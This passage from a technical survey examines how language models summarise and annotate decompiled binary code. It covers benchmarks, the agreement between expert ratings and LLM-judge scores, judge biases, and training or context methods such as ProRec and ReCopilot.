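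A training experiment raises a similar doubt. Shang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B further on 30,000 functions from other projects. The model's BLEU-4 score rose from 4.72 to 11.42, well above ChatGPT's, and its METEOR score rose from 22.56 to 30.71. BLEU-4 more than doubled, while METEOR, which is more tolerant of different wording, rose by about a third. This suggests that the model learned how the reference texts were phrased, though it may also have learned to understand pseudocode better.

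Other teams also use summaries written by language models instead of developers' comments. *C-ing Clearly* (2025) relies on such summaries and says that developers' comments can be terse and specific to the implementation. It also mentions MalS, a malware dataset for which a model wrote the reference texts from the malware's source code.

### Newer benchmarks, malware and obfuscated code

BinMetric, a benchmark from 2025, has 1,000 questions from 20 open-source projects and makes summarisation one of six tasks, alongside others such as decompilation. In *Beyond Text Matching*, the 2026 comparison of automatic metrics, summaries get a score that doesn't depend on a reference text. The models there include Mistral Large 3, from late 2025, as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are both from 2024. With examples in the prompt, their summarisation scores changed with the temperature, a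 setting that controls how random a model's output is:

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.46 | 64.41 | 63.37 |
| GPT-4o | 65.94 | 64.82 | 63.48 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.23 | 63.96 | 63.98 |

Each of the three models comes first in one column. The gaps between them are too small for an analyst to choose a model from the ranking.

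*BinXSight* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4, a current-generation model, to summarise whole stripped programs. The summaries had an average similarity of 0.6137 to the reference texts, at least 23% higher than summaries from the other methods tested. This score measures similarity to the reference text, not the share of statements that are true. The reference text printed for ghost, a malicious remote access tool, lists abilities such as capturing the screen and recording keystrokes, but also describes the program as "sophisticated" and a "significant threat", so a summary of a different remote access tool could match much of it.

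Shang and colleagues also tried ChatGPT on two pieces of real malware, without scoring the results. One was splinter, a Linux trojan that gives an attacker remote access. When given only two stripped functions, ChatGPT described their individual operations but not their purpose. When the researchers added the function that calls them, which still contained some readable text, ChatGPT correctly recognised that the two functions were related to decompressing data.

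The other was TrojanCockroach, which uses a function called `getRemovableDisk` to find the drive letter of a newly inserted disk and infect it. After several rounds of questions, ChatGPT said that the function returned the letter of a newly added drive, which Shang and colleagues count as a correct summary. But four of the five function names suggested in the printed conversation, such as `GetUnusedDriveLetter`, describe a letter that no drive is using. That is almost the opposite of what the function looks for, and it obscures the step that leads to infection. The researchers also left out parts of ChatGPT's answers that conflicted with the facts, so the example can't show how often it was wrong.

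These benchmarks don't measure how well models summarise deliberately obfuscated code. Al-Kaswan and colleagues call their pseudocode without names "obfuscated", but they only replaced the names with placeholders. Malware writers may also encrypt code or scramble the order in which it runs. Shang and colleagues left such techniques out of their test and expect models to do worse on code that uses them. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) deals with a related task, in which models try to undo the obfuscation in pseudocode.

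### Comparing models and judging single summaries

BinT5 had a BLEU-4 score of 58.82 on CAPYBARA's pseudocode with symbols and 11.26 on its stripped code. When Shang and colleagues ran it on their own benchmark, it scored 0.00. They attribute this to poor generalisation, which is probably part of the reason, since the projects were new to the model. But their benchmark also used a different decompiler, and its reference texts came from ChatGPT, whereas BinT5 had learned to write single sentences like those in developers' comments. BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score of a ten-word summary by e^(1 − 3), or 0.14, if the reference text has thirty words.

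Comparing scores from different benchmarks is of little use. Scores are more useful for comparing models tested on the same functions and reference texts, if the summaries are of similar length and none of the models wrote the reference texts. They can also show whether changing the input, such as by removing the symbols, affects a single model. A large gap in scores over 2,000 functions probably reflects a real difference in how closely the summaries match the reference texts. That difference could still be one of wording, and the gap doesn't show how many summaries are false.

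A single summary's score is a poor guide to whether the summary is true. For the stripped version of `rtp_sess_ssrc`, a cautious summary might be "Returns the number stored 4 bytes into a record, or 0 if the pointer is null". This is true, but its unsmoothed BLEU-4 is zero because the only word it shares with the developer's comment is "the". The summary is nearly trivial, but it is safer than a confident guess about what the number means.

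Useful summaries can score just as badly. Al-Kaswan and colleagues examined 25 low-scoring summaries that BinT5 wrote for pseudocode with symbols, and judged that around 11 were close in meaning to the developer's comment and probably very useful. For a function that switches a type of fast processor instruction on and off, the developer wrote "Toggle usage of SIMD instructions" and BinT5 wrote "Enable or Disable the Simd Channel". BinT5's summary had a BLEU-4 score of 0.0. "Channel" is the wrong word, but the summary tells an analyst roughly what the function does.

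## How experts' ratings compare with automatic scores

A score such as BLEU helps researchers choose between models only if reverse engineers also find the high-scoring summaries good. *Beyond Text Matching*, whose lead author, Xiuwei Shang, also led the sixteen-model comparison, collects experts' ratings of model outputs and checks which automatic scores produce a similar ranking. Its benchmark, BinJudgeBench, also records in detail what the experts counted as a good annotation.

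### Choosing outputs to rate

The team took 51 projects from GNU, a collection of free software, and compiled each one for six processor architectures (32-bit and 64-bit versions of ARM, x86 and MIPS) at four optimisation levels. After stripping the binaries and decompiling them with IDA Pro, they could match 346,596 functions with source code.

Eight models then worked on each of three tasks: naming a function, summarising it, and rewriting its pseudocode to look more like source code. The models that wrote summaries were BinT5, a similar small model called CP-BCS, ReCopilot, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three models specialised in code. For each task, the eight models produced almost 2.8 million outputs. The team drew 385 of these at random, then added 26 so that every combination of model, architecture and optimisation level appeared at least once. This gave 411 outputs per task and 1,233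 in all.

### The rating guideline

The experts gave each output a single overall score from 1 to 5, which had to reflect three criteria. These included semantic correctness, or how faithfully the output reflects what the pseudocode does and what it is for. They also included usefulness to the analyst, meaning how much mental effort the output saves and how close it comes to a higher-level version of the source code.

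The third depended on the task. A name should be specific and natural, follow common conventions and distinguish the function from similar ones. A summary should cover the key operations at a high level without translating the code line by line. Rewritten pseudocode should follow human programming habits without adding speculation. The guideline describes the five scores as follows:

| Score | All tasks | Names | Summaries | Rewritten pseudocode |
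|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, excellent | Highly accurate; saves the analyst a lot of effort | Specific, natural, clearly distinct from similar functions | Covers the key operations densely, without wordy translation | Highly idiomatic, no groundless speculation |
| 4, good | Mostly correct and helpful; small deviations that don't mislead | Correct but slightly generic | Covers nearly all key operations, slightly wordy | Follows most habits, very few groundless guesses |
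| 3, acceptable | Partly correct, of limited value; some deviations could mislead | Basically correct but too broad, breaks some conventions | Covers the basic functions, quite wordy | Follows basic habits, some unsupported speculation |
| 2, poor | Obvious errors, little help, significantly misleading | Weakly related, breaks conventions | Misses many operations, contains meaningless descriptions | Mostly unidiomatic; speculation makes it harder to check |
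| 1, bad | Fundamentally wrong and severely misleading | Unrelated or random characters | Irrelevant, wordy and meaningless | Completely unidiomatic, all hallucination |

By these rules, a summary of the encryption function `sub_1909` should get a 5 if it names AES-128 and CBC mode and explains the three arguments. It would probably get a 3 or less if it also claimed that the function pads the last block, because that claim could mislead an analyst. The guideline also penalises summaries that just restate each line, and Hu and colleagues similarly counted trivial comments separately.

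### What the experts saw and how far they agreed

The three experts were co-authors of the paper, and each had more than three years of reverse-engineering experience. They did not know which model had written each output. Besides the stripped pseudocode and the output, they could see the project's name, the compilation settings and the function's source code.

Seeing the source code makes errors in a summary easier to spot. An expert who can see the name `rtp_sess_ssrc` knows that the number the function returns identifies a stream. But analysts at work don't have the source, and it is hard for an expert who has seen it to judge how much a summary would help them. The expert might also underrate a cautious summary that says as much as the stripped code supports.

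The experts rated ten outputs per task together to agree on the standard, then rated the rest separately over about two weeks. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.80 for names, 0.71 for summaries and 0.66 for rewritten pseudocode.

The experts agreed fairly well on the summaries, but for 105 of the 411, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart, and the experts had to meet to settle on a final score. Across all three tasks, they disagreed mostly about outputs of middling quality. To check for bias, the team had an outside expert from industry rate 50 outputs per task. Adding those ratings changed the overall trends little.

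The final scores averaged 2.81 for summaries, 2.66 for rewritten pseudocode and 2.42 for names, all below "acceptable". The team included weak models to get a range of quality, so an analyst should expect higher scores from a good current model.

### How closely the scores follow the experts

The team compared the expert ratings with traditional metrics, such as BLEU, and with LLM judges. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the pseudocode, the output and the scoring rules, then scores the output from 1 to 5. It needs no reference text, which makes it attractive for malware and other programs without available source. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, considers the method especially suitable for code summaries because nobody can run a summary to test it.

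The main measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of outputs and checks whether the experts and the automatic score put the two in the same order. Leaving ties aside:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose the reference text is again "Encrypts a buffer with AES in CBC mode". The expert scores here are guesses based on the guideline:

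| Summary | Likely expert score | Smoothed BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Performs CBC encryption of the data using AES | 5 | 0.17 |
| Decrypts a buffer with AES in CBC mode | 2 | 0.86 |
| Sorts a list of numbers | 1 | 0.13 |

BLEU puts the false summary about decryption ahead of the true one, but both rank above the one about sorting, as they should. Two pairs are in the same order and one is in the opposite order, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. This is slightly better than BLEU's real result for summaries in BinJudgeBench. The figures below are tau multiplied by 100:

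| Traditional metric | Summaries | LLM judge | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 26.89 | Codestral | 48.44 |
| METEOR | 27.89 | GPT-4o | 65.94 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.12 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.36 |
| ChrF++ | 35.32 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.46 |
| SentenceBERT | 41.67 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.09 |
| Average of 11 metrics | 27.76 | Average of 9 judges | 62.79 |

Even the weakest judge matched the experts' ratings better than SentenceBERT, the best traditional metric, which compares the meanings of whole sentences. If there were no ties, the judges' average would correspond to ordering about 81% of pairs as the experts did, compared with 64% for the traditional metrics and 50% for guessing. The team attributes the traditional metrics' weaker results to poor reference texts and to the low scores they give correct summaries worded differently from the references.

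The paper's headline figures are 63.20% for LLM judges and 35.04% for traditional metrics. These are correlations, averaged over tau and two other measures and over all three tasks, not the percentage of the time that the judges were right. The comparison favours the judges a little, because the team reports each judge's results with the best of nine combinations of prompt and temperature. Over all nine, the judges' average tau for summaries drops to about 59, still more than twice the average for the metrics.

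The paper's figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 3 at different temperatures, such as Claude's 67.46 at 0.1, are also values of tau. They measure how well each model graded summaries, not how well it wrote them. Claude and Mistral Large 3 didn't write any of the summaries in the benchmark.

### Where judges and experts disagree

The judges' average score differed from the experts' by two points or more on 149 of the 1,233 outputs. Of these, 70 were names, 61 were pieces of rewritten pseudocode and only 18 were summaries. The experts disagreed strongly with each other on just 23 of the 149, so most of the judges' large errors were on outputs that the experts found fairly easy to rate.

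The team examined 100 of these cases. In 34, the pseudocode had no readable text or calls to known functions that could hint at its purpose, so the judges were guessing. In 14, the judges lacked context, such as the calling function or the meaning of a record's fields. In another 12, they rewarded an output that read well but that the code didn't support.

To test whether fluency raises the judges' scores, the team selected 100 fluent-sounding outputs from those the experts had rated 1 or 2. Of the judges' scores for these, 59.0% were above 3, compared with 46.7% for all the poorly rated outputs. The team considers the effect of fluency slight and attributes it mainly to plausible function names. But even the 46.7% is worrying, because it means the judges often rated bad outputs as good.

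Correlation doesn't measure this kind of leniency. A judge that always scored one point above the experts would have a perfect tau, as long as its scale had room for the extra point. LLM judges are therefore better suited to ranking summaries than to deciding whether a particular summary is safe to use.

### BinJudge and the choice of judge

No single setup was best for everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge of names, Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on summaries, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was clearly ahead on rewritten pseudocode. Results also varied with the prompt. For summaries at a temperature of 0.1, Gemini's tau was 66.36 with instructions alone, 68.09 with an example of each score, and only 60.77 when the prompt required step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

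With nine judge models, three kinds of prompt and three temperatures, there are 81 setups. The team built BinJudge, a small program called a router, to choose one of them for each output. A pretrained code model turns the pseudocode into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combines this with the type of task to predict which setup will work best. In training, each setup gets a value for each output:

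value = −[(judge's score − experts' score)² + 0.1 × scaled cost]

The scaled cost ranges from 0 to about 1. A setup that matches the experts' rating at the highest price scores −0.1, while one that costs almost nothing but differs from their rating by one point scores about −1. The router therefore learns to give accuracy much more weight than savings.

The team trained BinJudge on four-fifths of the rated outputs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every output had been in a test. Compared with the best fixed setup for each task, the results were:

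| Task | Best fixed setup, tau × 100 | BinJudge, tau × 100 | Relative gain | Cost compared with fixed setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 70.33 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 73.51 | 4.5% | 0.07 |
| Summaries | 68.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 72.45 | 6.4% | 0.61 |
| Rewritten pseudocode | 59.75 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 63.21 | 5.8% | 0.84 |

The paper reports that BinJudge gained 4.5% to 24.7% over the three fixed setups across all tasks, at 6% to 84% of the cost. The 24.7% is its gain over Gemini on rewritten pseudocode, where Gemini did poorly. Against the best fixed setup, BinJudge gained only 3 to 4.5 points. On summaries, it saved about two cents for every 82 graded, which matters only when grading a great many.

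The team also calculates that a perfect router would reach a tau of 98.40 for summaries. This probably exaggerates the room for improvement, because with 81 setups and only five possible scores, at least one setup will often match the experts by luck, which a router can't learn to predict. BinJudge also chooses a judge without seeing the summary to be graded, so it can't send a suspiciously fluent summary to a stricter judge.

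### Known biases and shared mistakes

Factors unrelated to quality can change a model judge's verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had models choose the better of two pieces of code and varied only the wording of the prompt. A distracting cue cut one GPT-based judge's accuracy on software tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. The order of the two pieces can also affect the choice, but BinJudgeBench avoids this by giving its judges one output at a time.

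Comments in code can also mislead a model acting as a judge. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether programs solved a given task. GPT-4o recognised 86.5% of the correct Java programs, but only 59.8% after the researchers added comments that misdescribed the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 79.3% of the faulty C++ programs, but only 63.5% when the programs began with the comment "correct code". These are older models, but false comments in annotated pseudocode might still distort a judge's grade of the surrounding code.

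Language models acting as judges may also favour their own writing. BinJudgeBench tested this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder, which had served as both writers and judges. Their scores correlated with the experts' about equally well for their own outputs and for those of others. But a model could be more lenient with its own work without lowering that correlation.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran a better test on summaries of ordinary source code in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. They compared the average scores directly with human ratings and found no sign that GPT-4-turbo favoured its own summaries.

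A judge with no such preference can still make the same mistake as the writer. For example, if both wrongly assume that `sub_1909` pads the last block, the judge will accept the writer's claim. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of overlap in answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As a result, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

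Switching to a newer automatic judge or adding a second one may not fix scoring errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automatic judge tended to make the same errors, and that more advanced models from the same vendors did too. BinJudge uses nine models, but it can't correct a mistake that all nine make. Nobody has measured how much judges' errors overlap on summaries of decompiled code.

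### Which summaries people prefer

BinJudgeBench doesn't show whose summaries the experts liked best, because the paper reports only averages over all eight writers. Crupi and colleagues do give ratings for each writer, though for source code instead of pseudocode. Nine people with a background in code summarisation rated 1,163 summaries of long Java and Python functions, with three people rating each summary. They scored its content, conciseness and readability separately. These are the averages for Java:

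| Writer | Content | Conciseness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 4.68 | 4.81 | 4.82 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.11 | 4.92 | 4.67 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 3.80 | 4.51 | 4.81 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 3.68 | 4.62 | 4.68 |
| The original developer | 2.97 | 4.80 | 3.71 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 2.88 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The developers' comments ranked second to last for content and last for readability, which is another reason to doubt their value as reference texts. But the raters were looking for a summary of everything a reader could infer from the code, and the developers may not have been trying to write one.

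The separate scores also show differences that an overall score would hide. CodeLlama 7B's summaries were concise and easy to read but often poor in content. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge in the study, agreed with people much more on content than on conciseness or readability. Its alpha for Java was 0.58 on content, 0.40 on conciseness and 0.29 on readability.

### What a single score leaves out

BinJudgeBench combines accuracy and usefulness in one score. A completely accurate summary that translates the code line by line doesn't fit any row of the guideline, because its wordiness fits a 3 or lower but the general description of a 3 is "partly correct". An expert might well give it a 3. A short, helpful summary with one misleading claim could also get a 3, although it is far more dangerous to an analyst. Hu and colleagues' two rates for DeGPT would have distinguished these cases.

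Decompiled code that is easier to read can be much less accurate. In *DecompileBench*, Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary decompilers with language models that rewrite or produce decompiled code. They put each recovered function back into its program and checked whether the program still ran in the same way. They also had an LLM judge, whose verdicts agreed well with those of experts, compare the code's quality. The judge rated the language models' code as more understandable than that of commercial tools, but its functional correctness was 52.2% lower.

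An automatic score that perfectly predicted the experts' ratings would still not show whether a summary improves an analyst's work, because the experts in BinJudgeBench never had to use the summaries to find a vulnerability or explain a program. Magin, Wache and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Scalable Evaluation of Software Understanding* that readability ratings are too easy to game. A tool that renamed `param1` to `server_address` would make code look clearer even if the parameter had nothing to do with a server.

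Magin and colleagues propose judging an improvement to decompiler output by testing what readers can work out from it. One group gets the ordinary output and another gets the improved version, and both answer the same questions, such as whether a function is more likely to be `getLength`, `getArea`, `getWidth` or `setLength`. If the second group does better, the improvement has helped. The readers can be people or language models, but it is not yet known whether a model's gains predict a person's.

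## Training and program context that improve function summaries

Some summaries are wrong because the model misreads the code. Others are wrong, or too vague to help, because the function doesn't contain enough information about its purpose. Better training can reduce misreading, but when information is missing, the model needs additional context, such as the functions that call the code or an example of similar source code. Many tools combine training with extra context, so working out which one improved the summaries takes some care.

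### What a single function leaves open

Liu and colleagues give an example from a program that decrypts files locked by the WannaRen ransomware. When a model summarised the functions one at a time, it described the decryption function as encryption, and the error carried over into the summary of the whole program. The model got it right when it was also given the related functions. Encryption and decryption are easy to confuse because the same code can do both. A stream cipher, for example, XORs data with a stream of key bytes in either case.

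In other cases, the model needs information about similar code in other programs. Liu and colleagues compared decompiled functions with 57 million open-source functions and gave the model the names of close matches as hints. For a program that runs small language models, one hint was `softmaxTransformInplace`. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities and is common in neural networks, so the hint helped the model identify the code as possibly part of a deep-learning program, whereas without it the model identified only numerical computation.

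### Adding source-like fragments to the prompt

Su, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Code Foundation Models are Transferable Binary Analysis Knowledge Bases*, presented a system called ProRec that provides this kind of outside knowledge. It has one model guess what the original source might have looked like, then gives the guesses to a second model that writes the summary:

1. A small model for binary code reads the disassembled function and turns each instruction into a list of numbers.
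2. A connecting network converts these numbers into a form that Code Llama, a model for source code, can read in place of words.
3. Code Llama proposes many function signatures (a name with its parameters). ProRec discards those that fit the binary poorly, and Code Llama writes the code for the rest.
4. A general model receives the pseudocode and the five best fragments. It describes the code, judges whether the fragments are relevant, and only then states the function's purpose.

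Su and colleagues trained the system on about 260,000 pairs of binary and source functions. They first trained the binary model to match disassembled functions with their source code, then trained the connecting network together with the binary model's last layer. They left Code Llama unchanged throughout.

They tested ProRec on 1,000 functions compiled without optimisation. For comparison, they also ran the general models with no fragments, and separately with five real source functions that a search had retrieved from the training data. The reference texts were the models' own summaries of the source code. CHRF measures how many short runs of characters a summary shares with the reference text. GPT-4 also scored each summary from 1 to 5 for functionality (what the function does) and domain (its general area, such as networking). A 3 for functionality means the summary only repeats low-level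 operations, and lower scores mean it is inaccurate.

| Model | Added to the prompt | CHRF | Functionality | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Nothing | 30.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Retrieved functions | 31.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | ProRec fragments | 33.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Nothing | 27.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Retrieved functions | 26.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | ProRec fragments | 27.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
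| Claude 3 Haiku | Nothing | 33.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Retrieved functions | 33.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | ProRec fragments | 34.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

ProRec raised the functionality scores of all three models' summaries, by amounts ranging from 0.1 points for Gemini to 0.6 for GPT-3.5. The paper's abstract reports only the largest gain, as 16.7%. These models are now far out of date, and newer ones probably need less help because they have learned from more source code.

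Retrieved functions made Gemini's summaries worse on all three measures. The search can find code with a similar structure but an unrelated purpose. For a function that takes an item off a queue, it returned one that merges sets of nodes and another that copies large integers, apparently because they had similar checks and loops.

Twelve people also rated 50 GPT-3.5 summaries for each method without knowing which method had produced them. They were PhD students or had PhDs, and some had experience in programming but not in reverse engineering. Functionality ratings averaged 4.22 with nothing added, 4.43 with retrieved functions and 4.62 with ProRec, and domain ratings averaged 4.29, 4.49 and 4.76. The raters therefore found retrieval helpful for GPT-3.5, whose automatic scores it had also raised, but they did not rate the Gemini summaries that retrieval seemed to harm.

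ProRec's fragments add knowledge from Code Llama's training but no new facts about the program, because Code Llama sees only the same function as the general model. Su and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write its own source-like versions and use those as hints. In a test on 100 function names, this extra step alone improved the names very little, raising the score from 16.8 to 17.0, compared with 21.8 for ProRec.

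### Adding the surrounding program

ReCopilot, by contrast, gives its model more of the program itself. By default, Chen and colleagues include functions one call away from the target, up to a limit of ten. If there are more, ReCopilot ranks them by how much readable information they contain:

score = 1 if the function has a name + min(1, 25 × strings ÷ lines) + share of called functions that have names

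The highest score is 3. A function with an error message every 25 lines gets the full point for strings. This scoring is a sensible way to save space, but it can't help much in a program with almost no names or strings left.

ReCopilot also traces variables from one function to another. In the prompt for the AES function `sub_1909`, it includes the fact that argument `a1` becomes `a2` inside `sub_14F7`. The model can then combine information about the same record from both functions without having to trace the variable on its own.

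To measure the effect of this data-flow information, Chen and colleagues removed it from the prompts for DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters. All scores are out of 100:

| Task | Without data flow | With data flow |
|---|---|---|
| Function names | 35.11 | 40.20 |
| Variable names | 17.01 | 18.21 |
| Variable types | 34.17 | 34.75 |
| Layout of records | 9.77 | 14.47 |
| Summaries | 59.78 | 56.90 |

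Data flow helped with names and records, but summaries got slightly worse. The drop may be noise, or the notes on variables may have led the model to include details that don't belong in a summary. Chen and colleagues didn't test without the callers and callees, so their results can't show whether including those functions improves summaries.

The whole-program summaries by Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that context helps. When GPT-5.4 summarised each function first instead of reading a group of related functions together, the average similarity to the reference texts fell from 0.6137 to 0.5181. The extra round of summarising discards detail, which may explain some of this drop, but the WannaRen error suggests that context matters too.

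Choosing the right functions also mattered. Sending the code to the model without sorting it into related groups gave a similarity of 0.4982, while grouping it by calls alone gave 0.5623. The best result came from also considering which functions resembled each other, sat close together in the binary or used the same data. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no difference (0.6125), so context mattered much more than which of these two models was used.

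Reverse engineers also rated the new method's summaries higher. Liu and colleagues had 27 experts examine programs themselves and then rate two summaries of each on five questions, such as whether the summary was complete. The new method averaged between 7.05 and 8.00 out of 10, while the strongest alternative for each program averaged between 3.95 and 4.49. The summaries described the purpose of whole programs, though, and the benefit for a single function could be smaller.

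Research on ordinary source code suggests how context can help with single functions. *Enhancing Neural Code Representation with Additional Context* (2025) examines 26 cases in which a summary written with context was better in every respect than one written from the code alone. In nine of them, the summary included a concept that appeared only in a called function. Summarizing `sub_1909` requires this kind of context, because the evidence for AES is in `sub_14F7`. More code doesn't always help. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) tested models on Java programs with disguised names and found that the models had more trouble recovering names in longer methods.

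### Training on code and explanations

ReCopilot's own model has only 7 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, which suits analysts who have to work offline. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and trained it in three stages:

- **Continued pretraining.** The model read 36 billion tokens of text and code. More than half came from samples that combined a stripped function's pseudocode with a version that had symbols, the source code and a comment. The order of the parts varied, so the model learned to predict each from the others.
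- **Supervised fine-tuning.** It then practised on about 403,000 worked examples, 111,000 of them on binary code. A general model had written the reasoning for the binary examples with the correct answer in view, and a second pass had checked it.
- **Preference training.** Finally, the model learned from 2,400 pairs of good and bad responses, mainly to make its output format more reliable.

The test covered 1,038 functions from 16 projects. An LLM judge answered four yes-or-no questions about each summary: whether it covered the function's behaviour, was accurate, avoided misleading the reader and was readable. The score is the average of the four. All the models below received the same kinds of context:

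| Model | Summaries | Function names | Variable names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 50.49 | 34.57 | 24.07 |
| ReCopilot without pretraining stage | 62.15 | 46.66 | 32.98 |
| ReCopilot before preference training | 67.60 | 51.17 | 44.01 |
| ReCopilot, final version | 65.21 | 50.59 | 43.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.90 | 40.20 | 18.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.32 | 43.63 | 25.36 |

Training raised ReCopilot's summary score almost 15 points above that of the ordinary Qwen model. Both models had the same context, so the gain doesn't come from better information. Some of it may come from better formatting, because 92% of ReCopilot's outputs were usable, compared with 71% of Qwen's. That difference alone would explain the gap if unusable outputs scored zero, but they probably didn't, since preference training slightly lowered the summary score even though it made more outputs usable.

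ReCopilot's advantage over large general models is mostly in names. It was far ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on variable names but slightly behind it on summaries. WPeChatGPT, an existing tool that used DeepSeek-V3 with its own prompt, scored 65.15 on summaries, practically the same as ReCopilot. ReCopilot's pretraining stage also helped names more than summaries, adding more than 10 points for variable names and about 3 for summaries.

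A summary can also score well despite misleading the reader, which is the most important kind of error. If it passes the other three questions, it gets 75, well above ReCopilot's average. ReCopilot can write inline comments as part of a detailed summary, but Chen and colleagues didn't score them separately.

*C-ing Clearly* more cleanly isolates the effect of showing C source to the model that writes the training explanations. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model explained about 17,000 assembly functions with access to their C source. The team instructed it to use the source for understanding but not to mention it. They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to write such explanations from the assembly alone. For comparison, they trained another copy of the smaller model on explanations the large model had written without the C source.

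The team tested the models on 500 functions, with two explanations from each model for every function. Pairing them in every combination gave 2,000 comparisons between any two models. GPT-4o chose the better explanation in each pair, in random order, and could declare a tie:

| First model | Second model | First preferred | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with C source | Trained without it | 57.09% | 41.15% |
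| Trained with C source | No special training | 85.95% | 13.30% |
| Trained without C source | No special training | 82.60% | 16.45% |
| Trained with C source in three steps | Trained without it | 46.65% | 52.40% |

Training on the large model's explanations produced most of the improvement, and the C source added a smaller gain. The way the large model used the source also mattered. When it analysed the C code first, then the assembly, and then wrote the explanation, the resulting small model did worse than the one trained without C.

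LLM judges can favour long answers, so the team compared the lengths of the explanations. The winning model wrote the shortest, averaging 873 tokens, compared with 1,074 for the model trained without C. The three-step version averaged 894 tokens but had the second-lowest win rate overall. Length therefore doesn't explain the ranking, but other biases might. The judge was given the C source, so it may have favoured explanations that resembled it, and no human experts rated the results.

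The test was also easier than real reverse engineering because the assembly was unoptimised and still contained function names. One function, `tls1_alert_code`, translates error codes for TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. The winning model's printed explanation describes the function only as mapping input values to return values through a table, and doesn't mention TLS, although the function's name is in the first line. In another printed comparison, GPT-4o praised an explanation of the same function for the "high-level insight" that it maps inputs to outputs, which an analyst would probably find close to trivial.

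In *ASMA-Tune*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also report large gains from training. They connected a small assembly model to a general one, much as ProRec does, and trained the combination on explanations and conversations written by GPT-4-Turbo. On 90 questions about assembly, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 63.67 to 90.21, ahead of GPT-4-Turbo at 85.09. But GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the reference answers and graded the results, so a model trained on its writing had an advantage.

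Their blind test with people is more convincing. Twenty experts compared descriptions of 20 assembly samples and rated those from a trained 13-billion-parameter model 9% higher overall than GPT-4-Turbo's, and also higher for accuracy. But 20 samples are very few, and the training material was far from perfect. Ten experts who checked 50 of GPT-4-Turbo's explanations rated them 3.65 out of 5 on average.

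### How a useful guess can become a false comment

One example in Su and colleagues' paper is a function that prepares a key for SAFER+, a cipher used in Bluetooth. From the pseudocode alone, GPT-3.5 wrote that the function seemed to manipulate and transform its input, which is true but of little use. Given a fragment from ProRec called `aes_key_expansion`, GPT-3.5 described the code as cryptographic and probably involving key expansion. But it also wrongly wrote that the function turned its input into "an encrypted or decrypted form", when the function only prepares the key.

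GPT-3.5 did not repeat the claim that the cipher was AES, but another model might have. The mistake would be plausible because both ciphers can expand a 16-byte key. An analyst could disprove the claim by counting the bytes the function writes, because it writes 272 (17 blocks of 16) and AES never needs more than 240. Without that check, the analyst might spend hours looking for AES code that doesn't exist.

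Asking the model to judge whether a hint is relevant doesn't fully solve the problem, since Gemini had that instruction when the retrieved functions made its summaries worse. Bad comments can also make summaries worse. When Su and colleagues placed comments from CP-BCS, an older summarisation model, in front of the pseudocode, GPT-3.5's CHRF score fell from 30.4 to 29.0, and GPT-4's ratings for both functionality and domain dropped to 3.0 or lower. An analyst's mistaken notes could presumably mislead a model in the same way.

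Training can also encourage unsupported guesses. A model that writes explanations with the C source in view has access to variable and field names that the assembly doesn't contain. If its explanations draw on those names, the smaller model learns to state facts that it can't infer from the assembly. For the stripped version of `rtp_sess_ssrc`, it might learn to describe the number as identifying the sender of a stream, when the code shows only that the number is stored four bytes into a record. ReCopilot's training carries a similar risk, because the model that wrote the reasoning already had the answers. Neither paper reports how many of the trained model's statements were false.

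## Line-by-line comments on x86 assembly in the REx86 study

A function summary can be useful even if it skips most of the lines, but a comment on a single instruction has to explain that instruction, which usually does very little by itself. Working out why the program needs the instruction is the hard part, and the evidence is often several lines away.

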